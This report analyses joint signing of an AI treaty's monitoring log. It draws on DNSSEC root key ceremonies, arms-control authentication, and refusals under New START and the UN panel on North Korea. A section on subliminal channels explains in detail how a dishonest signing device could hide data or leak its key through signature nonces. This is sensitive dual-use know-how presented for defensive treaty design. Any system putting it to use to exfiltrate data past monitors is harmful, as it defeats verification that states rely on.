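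Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if the officers can't attend, staff postpone the ceremony, provided the current signatures will last long enough. The officers may also send their metal keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. If there is no time for either, staff drill the boxes and sign without the officers, filming the event and attesting to what they did. If neither site is usable, IANA can generate a temporary key in an HSM elsewhere and publish it as the new root key.

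ICANN has good reason for these rules. If the signatures on the root zone's keys expired, computers that check DNSSEC would reject genuine answers, so IANA puts keeping the system running above keeping the quorum. But this means procedure and publicity, rather than cryptography, bind IANA to the quorum. The HSM won't sign without three officers' cards, but IANA has all the officers' cards. Its staff are restrained mainly by the likelihood of getting caught, since a secret signing could leave drilled boxes, broken seals and extra log entries for the officers and auditors to find.

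### What a hostile host could do

If the treaty copied this arrangement, with a guarded key and the delegates' credentials in one building, the host's security service could enter at night, order the guards to keep quiet, open the boxes, use the HSM to certify its own working keys, and replace the seals with copies. Even if the other states discovered the break-in at the next ceremony, the host would already have valid certificates. Publicity, which deters a nonprofit that depends on its reputation, may not deter a government that is preparing to break the treaty anyway.

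The host could also act openly, either by refusing visas to four delegations to prevent a quorum or by seizing the building and keeping the only copies of the key.

A host country might want to make a genuine ceremony look false. In a research agenda on treaty verification, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2010) asked how a host might use distraction or sleight of hand to discredit the authentication process, and noted that nobody had yet examined the human factors. A host could, for example, damage a seal while the delegates were looking elsewhere, blame a rival, and later disown every certificate from that day. The treaty should therefore specify what happens when a seal is damaged, such as setting the device aside and using a spare, so that the delegates don't have to negotiate it on the spot.

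### The dispute over the root key

Governments, companies and researchers argued over these problems before anyone signed the root zone. In November 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security sent a draft specification for signing it to 30 experts in eight countries, according to the Internet Governance Project, a group of policy researchers. Syracuse University said news of the document raised fears abroad that the US government planned to control the internet's "master keys".

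In *Securing The Root*, Kuerbis and Mueller (2007) proposed distributing the authority to sign the root zone among several nongovernmental organizations. Under the mechanism described in the Internet Governance Project's *A proposal for signing the root*, each organization would sign its own copy of the zone with its own keys. The company that maintains the zone would merge the copies, and each computer checking the result could rely on any of the signatures.

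This amounts to separate signatures with a threshold of one, so a dishonest organization could deceive everyone who relied on its key. The plan was to prevent this by comparing the copies before publication. In the comments, one reader objected that the signers would have little choice but to sign whatever the maintainer sent them. Another thought that a maintainer who could declare a signer "rogue" would have authority over all the signers. A treaty log avoids the second problem because verifiers count the signatures themselves. But Kuerbis and Mueller deliberately excluded governments to avoid the pitfalls of intergovernmental power sharing, and a treaty can't exclude them.

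VeriSign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) proposed guarding a complete key instead. The key would stay on a device the size of a cassette tape in VeriSign's building in Mountain View, California, with copies at its backup sites. The twelve organizations that operate the root servers, which publish the root zone, would each get a plastic key and choose a PIN. Each plastic key would contain only a serial number identifying the holder to the HSM. Any five holders could activate the device, and they would meet once a year to sign twelve monthly lists of keys. According to Kane's slides, *DNSSEC Root Zone Signing Proposal*, the custodian would keep the key safe "but cannot use it". In one respect, this plan would have restricted the custodian more than ICANN's arrangement does, because the operators would have held the credentials and known the PINs.

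The main objection was that American operators could sign on their own. DNSSEC Blog's *VeriSign wants to share (a small part of) the DNSSEC keys* (2008) relayed Kuerbis's point that nine of the twelve operators were in the United States, including an Army laboratory and a NASA research center. Any five of them could therefore produce a signature, as Internet Governance Project's *IGP Files Comments with NTIA on DNSSEC at the Root* (2008) also warned. A threshold of ten would have guaranteed a foreign signer, but any three operators could then have blocked a signature by refusing. Kuerbis suggested a quota for international operators, similar to Simmons's rules for rival teams.

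The group's comments also raised two commercial worries. VeriSign ran the largest top-level domain and could have refused to sign its competitors' records. And once software everywhere relied on a single root key, switching to another arrangement would become much more expensive, locking in the key's first controller.

In October 2008, NTIA, the US agency that then supervised the root zone, asked the public about six options in *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name*. One option resembled a proposal from ICANN and another resembled one from VeriSign. In the sixth, several organizations would hold shares of the key under a rule such as three of five. NTIA suggested no final numbers and warned that more participants would make key management more complex.

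The sixth option also left unclear whether the operators would sign without reassembling the key. NTIA cited research on threshold signatures, which make this possible, but the accompanying diagram, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, has the operators use their shares to "reconstitute" the key, which would expose all of it to whoever controlled the machine.

Other experts cared more about speed. Hoffman (2008) and six colleagues wrote in *Comments regarding the signing of the DNSSEC root* that either IANA or the root server operators would be acceptable as the signer. Individual domains were already publishing their own keys, and each one that did so made the later move to a single root key harder. The letter also warned that many internet users would not trust a government agency, a UN agency or a new multinational body.

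In June 2009, ICANN (2009) announced that it would manage the key signing key and VeriSign the zone signing key, as an interim arrangement. Neither this announcement nor NTIA's *Commerce Department to Work with ICANN and VeriSign* (2009) gives the reasons for this division. Technical experience alone doesn't explain it. CircleID's *DNSSEC Root Signature Almost There* argued that VeriSign could have applied its expertise in signing certificates to the key signing key, which is more sensitive. The division probably appealed to the government because it gave both rivals a role, needed no new institution and could start quickly.

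The interim arrangement is still in place 63 ceremonies later. Treaty negotiators should expect any temporary custodian to stay longer than planned, and should agree on how the keys will be permanently controlled before the first ceremony.

### Changes for a treaty

A hostile host loses most of its opportunities if nothing left at the site can sign. The table lists the changes this requires. They are inferences from the weaknesses above, and no published AI treaty proposal contains them.

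| DNSSEC root | Treaty log | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Complete keys at two American sites | A share or a separate key on each state's own soil | Each state must protect its own device |
| Officers' credentials in the operator's safe | Each state keeps its own credentials | A careless state may lose them |
| The operator chooses the HSM | Each state chooses an HSM it trusts | Several states may choose the same model |
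| The HSM supplies the randomness for the key | Every state contributes randomness | A dishonest HSM can ignore the contributions |
| One signing program for everyone | Programs that the states write independently | All of them may follow the same flawed specification |
| The operator's cameras and a public audience | Observers from rival blocs with their own cameras | The host can still stage a confusing incident |
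| Two permanent sites | A neutral or rotating site | The host can refuse entry |

An attacker would now have to break into sites in seven countries, instead of one building, to certify a false working key. Delegates could still bring their HSMs to a common meeting, or the states could sign at home and exchange the results. Signing at home would require 90 observers per ceremony if each state received one from every other state. Two observers per site, one from each rival bloc, would reduce that to about 20.

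Observers make it harder for a state to disown a signature, though they can't stop the state from misusing a key that it keeps at home. A government that signed in front of two rivals can't easily claim a month later that intruders made the signature.

A shared key gets its randomness from every state through distributed key generation, and with separate keys, each state is responsible for the randomness of its own key. The guarded key is the difficult case because a supplier who secretly weakened the HSM's random number generator could predict the key. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that NSA deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers. As a precaution, each delegate could load 32 random bytes into the HSM, which would combine them with its own. The result would be unpredictable if even one delegate's bytes were random and secret. But the delegates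 can't see whether the HSM used their bytes, so they would still have to trust its program.

As with checkpoints, the states should not all rely on one program. Each state's own software could build the certificate from the agreed names, keys and dates, and sign only if its version matched the proposed one byte for byte. The treaty would have to specify the certificate's format down to the order of the fields, because two correct programs might otherwise produce different bytes.

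A neutral host has less reason to interfere, but its police can still enter the building and a stronger country can put pressure on its government. Rotating the ceremony among the participating states spreads the opportunity to interfere among them. With quarterly ceremonies and ten states, each state would host once every two and a half years. Rotation works well if the delegates take their HSMs home afterwards. A key kept under guard at the ceremony site would have to travel between sites or exist in ten copies, so a single neutral site is better for that arrangement.

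### One reviewed design or a device from each bloc?

States that can't build their own HSMs will have to buy them, possibly from a company in a rival state. Aarne and Petrie discuss how rival states could come to trust the security hardware in AI chips, and their arguments also apply to signing devices.

The cheapest way to get a device the states trust is to review an existing product. But manufacturers usually design against commercial threats and hurry to release their products, and a subtle backdoor can survive a review. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan give reviewers more to examine. If the most suspicious states still weren't satisfied, engineers from both blocs could design a new device together and justify each choice to one another. Aarne and Petrie think joint design is most useful for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because engineers can't prove physical defenses correct,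 as they sometimes can with software.

Blocs that can't cooperate that closely could each build a processor to the same specification and put both in one device that locks itself if their outputs differ. A third state could trust the device as long as the two blocs didn't collude. However, both blocs would have to trust the part that compares the outputs, which Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting with nested enclosures from different blocs. In their example, security costs rise from 5% to 10% of a chip's price. That increase would hardly matter for a few dozen HSMs.

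For a signing key, though, duplicate processors create a new risk, because both need the private key and either bloc's processor could leak it. The states can avoid this by using separate signatures with a bloc rule, where each bloc's device has a different key and signatures from both are required. The verifier then checks that both devices signed the same data, and nobody has to build a common enclosure. A jointly reviewed design is worth the effort only for equipment that rivals have to share, such as a guarded HSM or a monitoring device inside a data center.

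Even if the design is perfect, the factory may not have followed it. For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing and imaging one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The same rate would be useless for HSMs, because an attacker needs to compromise only a few. The states should buy more HSMs than they need and take many apart. If they bought 40 and dismantled 20, they would have a 76% chance of dismantling at least one compromised device if there were two, and a 95% chance if there were four.

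No single state should control which devices the inspectors open. The states could number the 40 devices from 0 to 39, and each state could secretly choose a number in that range. Each state then publishes a hash of its number combined with some random text. Without the random text, the others could find the number by trying all 40. Once all ten hashes are public, the states reveal their numbers, add them up and divide by 40. The remainder is the number of the device to open. The result is random if at least one state chose its number at random. A state that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its number, so the treaty should let the others inspect any device that state supplied.

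### Signatures on treaty monitoring data

Arms control had to deal with shared equipment long before AI. In a test ban, the monitoring state wants a sensor on the host's territory, where the host could tamper with the data. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, explains that authentication covers both whether the equipment reports accurately and whether the data came from it unaltered. A signature helps only with showing that the data came from the equipment unaltered.

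The host may also worry that a foreign device sending encrypted data could be sending anything. Simmons and others at Sandia addressed this with "authentication without secrecy". The device encrypts each reading together with an agreed pattern, and the host has a key that lets it decrypt and read every message but not forge one.

Simmons later extended the method to several parties in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), by linking two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can produce an undetectable forgery unless all the parties collude, and outsiders can check the result. The ten-state log applies the same principle with a threshold of seven.

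The nuclear test ban's worldwide monitoring network uses a simpler version. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, also from Sandia, recommended public-key methods for monitoring that involves many states. *Putting the CTBT into Practice* reports that the network authenticates data at the source and that overlapping coverage by many stations adds assurance.

### Messages hidden in signatures

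While working on treaty verification, Simmons found that a signature can carry a secret message that the host can't detect. He called this a subliminal channel. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a system the United States was considering in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. A device in each silo would report whether a missile was present, with a signature that the United States could not forge.

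Ten hidden bits would have been enough to defeat the plan, because they can distinguish 1,024 silos. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out in *The Newton Channel* that knowing the silos' locations could have helped the Soviet Union carry out a first strike.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example with one hidden bit. The device has two secret encryption keys, but the host knows about only one. Either key turns the report into a message that the host's key decrypts correctly. The device uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host sees a correct report each time, so it has no reason to suspect anything.

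Later papers give the mathematics in full, so the channel is not in doubt, but its history has gaps. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) could not reconstruct the original attack from Simmons's account, and reported a reader's doubt about his description of the arms treaty behind it. The NSA accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

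Schnorr signatures can carry a much longer message. A recipient who knows the private key s can calculate the nonce from the signature, because k = z − cs. In the earlier three-party example, z was 10, c was 5 and s was 9, so k was 10 − 45, or 9 modulo 11. The signer could have chosen 9 as a code. With Ed25519, the nonce can carry about 32 bytes.

ML-DSA signatures have about a hundred times as much room for hidden data. Someone who knows s₁ can subtract cs₁ from z and recover the whole mask. In ML-DSA-65, the mask has 1,280 numbers of about 20 bits each, or 3.2 kilobytes. A monitoring device that signed its hashes every hour could leak 28 megabytes a year. Leaking a one-terabyte AI model would take over 35,000 years, but 28 megabytes could hold thousands of pages of research notes.

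A signer can hide a short message in a valid signature, even for a recipient who doesn't know the private key, by trying one nonce after another until the signature happens to contain the right bits. Anderson and colleagues estimate about a thousand tries for ten bits. A dishonest HSM could use this method to leak its own key to its manufacturer. Ed25519 and ML-DSA keys both come from 32 secret bytes, which would fit into 26 signatures at ten bits each. An HSM signing hourly checkpoints would leak its key in just over a day, and one signing nine certificates a quarter would do so at the third ceremony.

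### What limits hidden messages today

Hiding each additional bit in a signature doubles the number of tries, so hiding 40 bits in one signature would take about a trillion. Anderson and colleagues also found a wider channel in ElGamal, an older scheme, that lets anyone read the hidden message without the full private key. That channel disappears in groups of prime order, which Schnorr signatures normally use.

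The treaty can remove much of the remaining room by taking away the signer's choices. It could require the deterministic nonces that a single Ed25519 signer already uses, or ML-DSA's equivalent, so that each message has only one correct signature. But a verifier with only the public key can't tell whether the signer followed this rule.

The host could check a monitoring device's signatures for hidden messages after they are sent. In one of Simmons's systems, the host received each secret key as soon as the device had used it. Similarly, the inspecting state could reveal the device's private key at the end of each quarter, after the treaty's log had permanently recorded all the signatures. The host would recalculate every signature, and any difference would expose a hidden message. This deters leaks but doesn't prevent them, because the message would already have left the building. The method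 is unsuitable for checkpoint keys, because anyone with a revealed key could forge old checkpoints.

Joint signing can prevent most leaks. If the host and the inspecting state each build one half of a monitoring device, and both halves must take part in a FROST signature, the final nonce depends on both. The half that commits last could try many values and pick one that leaks information through the final nonce, so both halves should publish hashes of their commitments before revealing them, as in key generation. A dishonest half could then only accept the result or abort, and the host would notice repeated failures. The halves should exchange partial signatures only inside the device, because a partial signature can carry a full-length message to anyone who knows the key share that produced it.

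FROST is vulnerable to quantum computers, and the threshold versions of ML-DSA are not yet ready for this use. Until they are, a monitoring device would have to rely on calculated values and later disclosure of the key. The host can also insist that the device produce few signatures, use a fixed format with no optional fields, and release signatures at fixed times so that it cannot send a message by varying its delays.

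## When states refuse to sign

The safeguards described so far are meant to stop a minority of states from signing something false, but none of them can make a state sign. If four of the ten states refuse to sign, neither a checkpoint nor a certificate can get the seven signatures it needs.

### Five kinds of refusal

A signature can be missing for five different reasons, and the others need to know which one they are facing.

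| Case | What the other states observe | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| A state cannot attend | An empty seat at a ceremony, while its hourly signatures still arrive | Nothing at first, but certificates run out if too few delegates can meet |
| It disputes one checkpoint | One missing signature and an objection | That checkpoint, if three others agree with the objection |
| It blocks signing as leverage | Missing signatures on every log, and a demand | All signing, if three others join |
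| It stalls and blames its equipment | Late or missing signatures, and a report of a fault | The same as open blocking, but the others can't be sure it is deliberate |
| It leaves the treaty | A formal notice | Its signatures, and probably the monitoring of its own data centers |

Fewer than four refusals also make signing less reliable, because they leave less margin for ordinary outages. If each remaining state is available 90% of the time, the chance of getting seven signatures falls from 98.7% with no refusals to 94.7% with one, 81.3% with two and 47.8% with three.

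Each checkpoint covers all earlier entries, so a state that thinks an entry is false might feel obliged to refuse every checkpoint from then on. The treaty can avoid most such disputes by defining a signature to mean only that the log has grown correctly since the last checkpoint. The objecting state could then sign and have its objection added to the log as a new entry. If the operator left the objection out, the state would have a good reason to refuse the next checkpoint.

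### Technical trouble or an excuse?

On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a Russian military site killed several nuclear workers. Two days later, the two nearest Russian stations in the network that monitors the nuclear test ban stopped sending data. The Independent reported that Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019) counted five silent stations, and noted that the test ban organization pays for them but Russia's Defence Ministry runs them. Reuters' *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline* (2019) reported suspicions of tampering, which the Kremlin dismissed. TASS reported that by August 20, two of the stations were transmitting again and filling in the missing data.

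The other countries could not tell whether a fault or an order had caused the silence. A treaty log makes this easier to test. Even an ML-DSA-65 signature takes up only 3.3 kilobytes, so a state whose network is down could have its embassy deliver one on a memory card. The treaty could require delivery within two days and count a failure to deliver as a refusal. The state could then blame only a fault in its signing device, which inspectors could ask to see.

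### Four refusals among ten

Suppose states 7 to 10 stop signing at noon on a Monday. The data centers keep adding entries, and states 1 to 6 keep checking the log and signing with their separate working keys. Verifiers reject each new checkpoint because it has only six signatures.

The record up to Monday noon is unaffected. The newer entries have some protection, because the operator can't alter them without the six states noticing, and those states can continue their random challenges. But the other four states, and anyone outside the treaty, have to trust the six. If all six were dishonest, they could rewrite everything since Monday noon.

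If one of the four returns a month later, the next checkpoint with seven signatures covers every entry added during the gap. Before signing, the returning state should ask for consistency proofs from the last full checkpoint to each six-signature checkpoint, and from each of those to the new one. A short refusal therefore does little harm, as long as the operators have kept their data.

A longer boycott could outlast the certificates. If the treaty followed the DNSSEC timetable and the four states boycotted a ceremony on November 12, the current certificates would expire around January 10, 59 days later. If they attended that ceremony and boycotted the next, the certificates would last until about April 12. Once the certificates expired, verifiers could no longer confirm which working keys belonged to the six states.

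If the four left for good, the remaining six couldn't certify a new member list, because that also takes seven signatures. They would have to create a new ceremony key and install it on every verifier, including monitoring devices sealed inside data centers. The treaty should specify how they may do this.

### Russia and New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. It relied on inspections and on each side reporting its own forces, without any joint signature. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) describes how this arrangement broke down. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities and said that American visa and travel restrictions were keeping Russian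 inspectors away. The United States replied that the treaty allowed exemptions only for specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had named none.

In November 2022, Russia called off a meeting of the New START treaty's commission four days before it was due. On February 21, 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, stressing that Russia was not withdrawing. In about six months, Russia had gone from saying it could not take part on fair terms to openly refusing. According to *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023), Putin's conditions for resuming included an end to American support for Ukraine, a demand unrelated to counting warheads.

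The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls the suspension "legally invalid". The United States stopped sending its own twice-yearly data in March 2023 and its routine notifications in June. Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* adds that the United States refused inspections on its territory and withheld data from missile tests, but kept to the limits on its forces. The measures were reversible and meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but they did not succeed.

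Russia promised to respect the limits as well, but nobody could check whether it did. In its last declaration, from September 2022, it reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the US State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit in 2024. The department was confident of no large breach but thought a small one possible. It also conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. The treaty expired in February 2026, and talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

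A ten-state treaty should define suspension, since a state may prefer it to leaving. It should also forbid states from retaliating by withholding signatures. If two states refused to sign and two others retaliated by refusing too, the four refusals together would stop the log. States should retaliate in some other way, such as by suspending the refusing state's right to inspect.

### The veto that ended a UN panel

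The second precedent is the Panel of Experts that investigated violations of United Nations sanctions on North Korea, which needed regular renewal by the Security Council. The Council renewed its mandate unanimously for 14 years. On March 28, 2024, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to renew it again and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel*).

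The other members had tried to bargain. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes a final draft that made the panel's midterm report confidential and said the Council was prepared to review the sanctions within about a year. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire unless the Council renewed them annually. South Korea's delegate said Russia had taken the panel "hostage". The American delegate pointed out that the panel had begun to report on Russia's violations, and Russia's delegate called the panel biased and a weapon of the West.

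The sanctions stayed in force after the panel's end. In October 2024, the United States and ten of its allies and partners set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Neither Russia nor China takes part. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) draws on information from member governments and open sources. The team warned 35 countries before publication so that they could respond. North Korea dismissed MSMT as a "ghost group" backed by the United States, according to *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026).

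AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports a human rights group's finding that North Korean coal exports have recovered. The timing doesn't prove that the UN monitoring panel would have prevented the recovery, since it could only investigate and report.

Six treaty states that carried on with their own log would be in a similar position to the eleven. They would keep much of the information, but the four states that refused could call the new log partisan. Renewal dates are also a natural time for states to make demands, and a treaty with quarterly ceremonies would have four such dates a year.

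### The root key ceremony of April 2020

When the pandemic began, the managers of the DNSSEC root key also risked having too few participants for a ceremony, though nobody was trying to obstruct it. The ceremony was planned for April 23, 2020, in Culpeper, Virginia, and required three of that site's seven crypto officers. On March 31, Davies (2020) wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that some participants had withdrawn for personal reasons or because of government or company restrictions, and that others had no flights. ICANN's rules already allowed a ceremony with staff alone, but IANA (2020) acknowledged in its slides that nobody had clearly defined when staff could use this option.

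The board approved a sequence of fallbacks on April 16, set out in ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020):

1. Hold the ceremony as planned.
2. Hold it with the three Culpeper officers who lived in the United States, which left no margin for illness.
3. If that was not possible by May 8, hold it near Los Angeles with a minimum of local staff.
4. If even that had failed by June 19, stop signing the root zone and ask network operators around the world to turn off DNSSEC checks.

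Without a ceremony, those checks would have started to fail in July.

ICANN used the third option. Four officers gave the keys to their deposit boxes to stand-ins in the Los Angeles area. The stand-ins were IANA staff, according to Davies in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. The Register (2020) reported that the officers wrapped the keys in opaque material and sent them in tamper-evident bags. The stand-ins opened the bags only during the ceremony, so each officer could watch remotely and confirm nobody had touched the key.

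Myasoedov (2020) had warned on a mailing list that opening the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system of community representatives. ICANN acknowledged the risk to trust. It kept the outside auditor, published the recordings as usual and let viewers of the live broadcast raise concerns during the ceremony.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) shows that the participants signed the working keys for three quarters instead of one so that they could avoid another ceremony in 2020. ICANN kept the signatures for the later quarters and released them to Verisign on the normal schedule.

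The handover worked because the officers wanted the ceremony to succeed and trusted the staff. A treaty state that lent its credentials to a rival would take the same risk as Axie DAO, which forgot to revoke a permission that later helped thieves rob the Ronin bridge. Signing at home in front of observers would be safer.

### What can the states sign in advance?

Certificates suit advance signing because the states know the keys and dates in them beforehand. If the states signed certificates for the next three quarters at each ceremony, a boycott on November 12 would leave them with enough to last until about July 11 of the next year, which is eight months instead of two.

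The certificates should carry a start date, so nobody could use one early. Each state could then keep a full set, and no custodian could pressure the others by refusing to release them. But then nobody could withhold the certificates if someone stole the working keys or a state left the treaty. Assuming the usual overlapping slots, the last signature from the 2020 ceremony would have expired almost a year after the ceremony, about twice ICANN's current limit of 180 days.

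States can't sign checkpoints in advance, because checkpoints depend on entries that don't exist yet. They could only certify a spare key in advance and let its holder sign whatever the log turned out to contain. The holder could then sign alone, which joint control was meant to prevent.

### Giving reasons and publishing incomplete signatures

Several other remedies could shorten a refusal or limit its effects. Aarne and Petrie discuss some of them for updates to the rules on AI chips. Applying them to a log key is this report's inference, and no published AI treaty proposal does so.

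A treaty could require each refusing state to sign a statement of its reasons within a day, naming the checkpoint and the check that failed. If the state says a consistency proof is invalid, anyone can repeat the calculation. The reason must be specific, as the argument over New START's exemption shows, and the treaty should treat a general complaint about another state's conduct as blocking. A state could still abuse the rule by citing secret intelligence that nobody can check, or by raising a new objection every hour, but its statements would at least put the pattern on record.

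The willing states could also publish their six signatures. Any one of the four refusers could then complete the checkpoint by adding its own, so the block would last only as long as all four kept refusing. But the six might present the partly signed checkpoint as official before the others had time to check it. Verifiers should label it as incomplete.

Publishing incomplete signatures is riskier with FROST, where the partial signatures work only for a fixed list of signers. If six states on a list of seven publish theirs, the seventh can finish the signature privately and keep the only copy. It could then reveal the signed checkpoint when doing so was most useful to it, or never. If the document were a certificate, it would hold a valid certificate that the other states had never seen. The six should instead sign the checkpoint with their own ordinary keys.

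### A lower quorum after a deadline

The treaty could let six states sign if no seventh signature arrives within, say, 72 hours. This would defeat a block by exactly four states, but it would also reward anyone who could make four states look absent. Six colluding states could cut the other four's network connections, or one of the six could host a ceremony and delay the four delegations' visas. After three days, the six could sign a false checkpoint, and it would be valid even though the ordinary rule requires a seventh signature.

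Conflicting checkpoints also become easier to sign. A normal quorum of seven and an emergency quorum of six can overlap in only three states, so three dishonest states, rather than four, could get both versions signed. With two emergency quorums, two dishonest states would be enough. Lowering the quorum to five would remove all protection against this.

Building the delay into the verifiers is also hard. A sealed device can read a clock, but it can't distinguish a refusal by four states from somebody blocking their messages. With a shared key, the states would need a second key with a threshold of six. Its shares would exist from the start, so six states could sign with it on the first day and put a later date on what they signed.

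If the states want a deadline anyway, they should restrict what it allows. A six-signature checkpoint could lapse after thirty days unless a seventh state confirms it, the same limit the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues puts on urgent changes. The absent states should be able to stop the countdown by sending an objection through an embassy. The lower quorum should never be enough to change the member list.

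### Extending an old authorization

Extending something the states have already approved is less dangerous than approving something new with fewer signatures. In Aarne and Petrie's design, each set of chip rules lasts for a limited time, such as three months, and the chips lock down when it expires. This ensures that everyone installs the current rules, but it also lets any approver threaten the others with a lockdown by refusing to sign the next update. The danger is greatest if one state has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, because it could then disable everyone else's chips without losing its own.

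This is why they would let fewer approvers extend the current rules. Six treaty states could likewise renew an unchanged list of working keys for one more quarter. Extending a checkpoint would not help, because an old checkpoint contains no information about new entries.

The extension can be abused too. Aarne and Petrie point out that with three approvers, two could still refuse together and make demands of the third. Chips could prove which version they are running, which would help expose a state that had secretly extended the old rules, but the state could claim that those chips were lost in transit. In the treaty, six states that benefited from an old key list could keep renewing it instead of agreeing to a new one, even after a key on it had become suspect. A limit of one or two extensions would reduce this risk, but states withholding their signatures to extract concessions could then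 wait for the last extension to expire.

### A restrictive fallback

Chips could revert to a stricter set of rules, which Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset, instead of locking down completely. It would always allow small computations, and perhaps most uses other than AI research. If expiry did less harm, threatening to refuse would give a state less leverage, and the states might not need extensions.

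For a treaty log, the fallback could apply whenever a data center has gone a week without a valid checkpoint. The center could keep running approved models but would have to stop training new ones. States with large AI industries would then have a strong reason to keep signing. States with few data centers would lose little, so four of them could halt their rivals' research by refusing to sign. A state with a hidden data center would gain the most, because it could continue its research after the others had stopped.

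Aarne and Petrie also expect a baseline ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions of their chips, and they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely. Without such chips, the fallback would depend on each host government keeping its promises.

### What should states presume when signing stops?

The treaty could also state what a missing signature means. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a violation or as a sign of one, but this leaves open whom to blame. If the treaty presumed that a data center had run forbidden research during any unsigned hour, four states could incriminate a rival just by refusing to sign its checkpoints.

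The presumption should therefore fall on whoever withheld the evidence, which is the operator if entries are missing and the refusing state if only its signature is missing. Even then, refusing to sign shouldn't count as proof of secret research. The State Department made this distinction under New START when it found Russia in violation for withholding data and stopping inspections but did not conclude that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit. A treaty could provide for extra inspections of the refusing state's own data centers after an unexplained refusal.

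If missing entries count against a state, someone could incriminate an innocent state by cutting its cables. The accused state should be able to defend itself by producing the traffic it kept and the hashes that the monitoring devices signed at the time. Inspectors could then test a random sample of that traffic, as they would in an ordinary challenge.

The other difficulty is how quickly to respond to a missing signature. Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement based on verification discourages cheating because the other parties can respond as soon as they detect it, leaving the cheater little head start. An automatic response to a missing signature would be just as fast, but a broken cable could then set off the collapse of the treaty. Allowing a few days to deliver signatures by hand would prevent this and would be unlikely to give a cheater a decisive lead.

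### The case for a veto

Besides these ways around a blocked signature, Aarne and Petrie consider letting any major state stop AI development by withholding its signature. Development could then continue only with the consent of all major states, which they think could be justified for a technology that might threaten humanity's existence. To limit the damage, the veto could apply to chips used for AI research but not to those that run existing systems, especially critical ones. They add that some might welcome the bargaining power, since a group of states could use it to demand higher safety standards or a fairer share of the benefits.

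If four of the ten treaty states have found a false entry that the operator won't correct, refusing to sign is the only way they can keep the treaty's signature off it. Everyone can see that they have refused, whereas a log that kept running with a reduced quorum might look normal to an official who didn't count the signatures. However, the same rule also lets states block an accurate record. Russia defended its veto of the UN panel as a similar refusal to endorse biased reports, while the South Korean delegate compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

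The argument for a veto is weaker for checkpoints than for member lists and rules, because an old checkpoint can't substitute for a new one. But a new checkpoint can also be preserved without lowering the quorum. If six states sign and four refuse, the six can publish their signatures and act on evidence they have checked themselves, while the four can still truthfully say that the checkpoint is not endorsed under the treaty.

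## When key shares are lost or stolen

A state may be willing to sign but unable to because it has lost its share of the key. A lost share caused a similar problem in November 2025 for the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which had just held an online election for seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the votes, and the count needed all three parts. IACR (2025) announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost his part through an honest mistake, so nobody could ever learn the result. The association voided the election, started a new one, and promised its trustees a written procedure and a new rule under which any two of the three could decrypt the votes.

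Requiring two of the three trustees instead of all three makes losing the key much less likely, but it also lets two trustees secretly count the votes together. If each trustee independently had a 3% chance of losing their share in a year, the chance of losing the key would fall from 8.7% to 0.26%. A reader commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) suggested requiring three of five trustees, which would prevent two from colluding to count the votes and would allow for two lost shares.

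IACR lost a decryption key, which destroyed the result of the election. Losing a signing key does less damage, because although the ten states could not sign anything new, anyone could still verify the old checkpoints with the public key.

### The chance of losing the key

A seven-of-ten key can still sign after three shares are lost, but not after four, so the risk of losing the key depends heavily on how promptly lost shares are replaced. Suppose, for illustration, that each state has a 3% chance of losing its share in any year, independently of the others. If lost shares are never replaced, the chance of losing at least four within ten years is about 25%. If they are replaced at the end of each year, the chance that four or more are ever missing at once during that time falls to about 0.15%.

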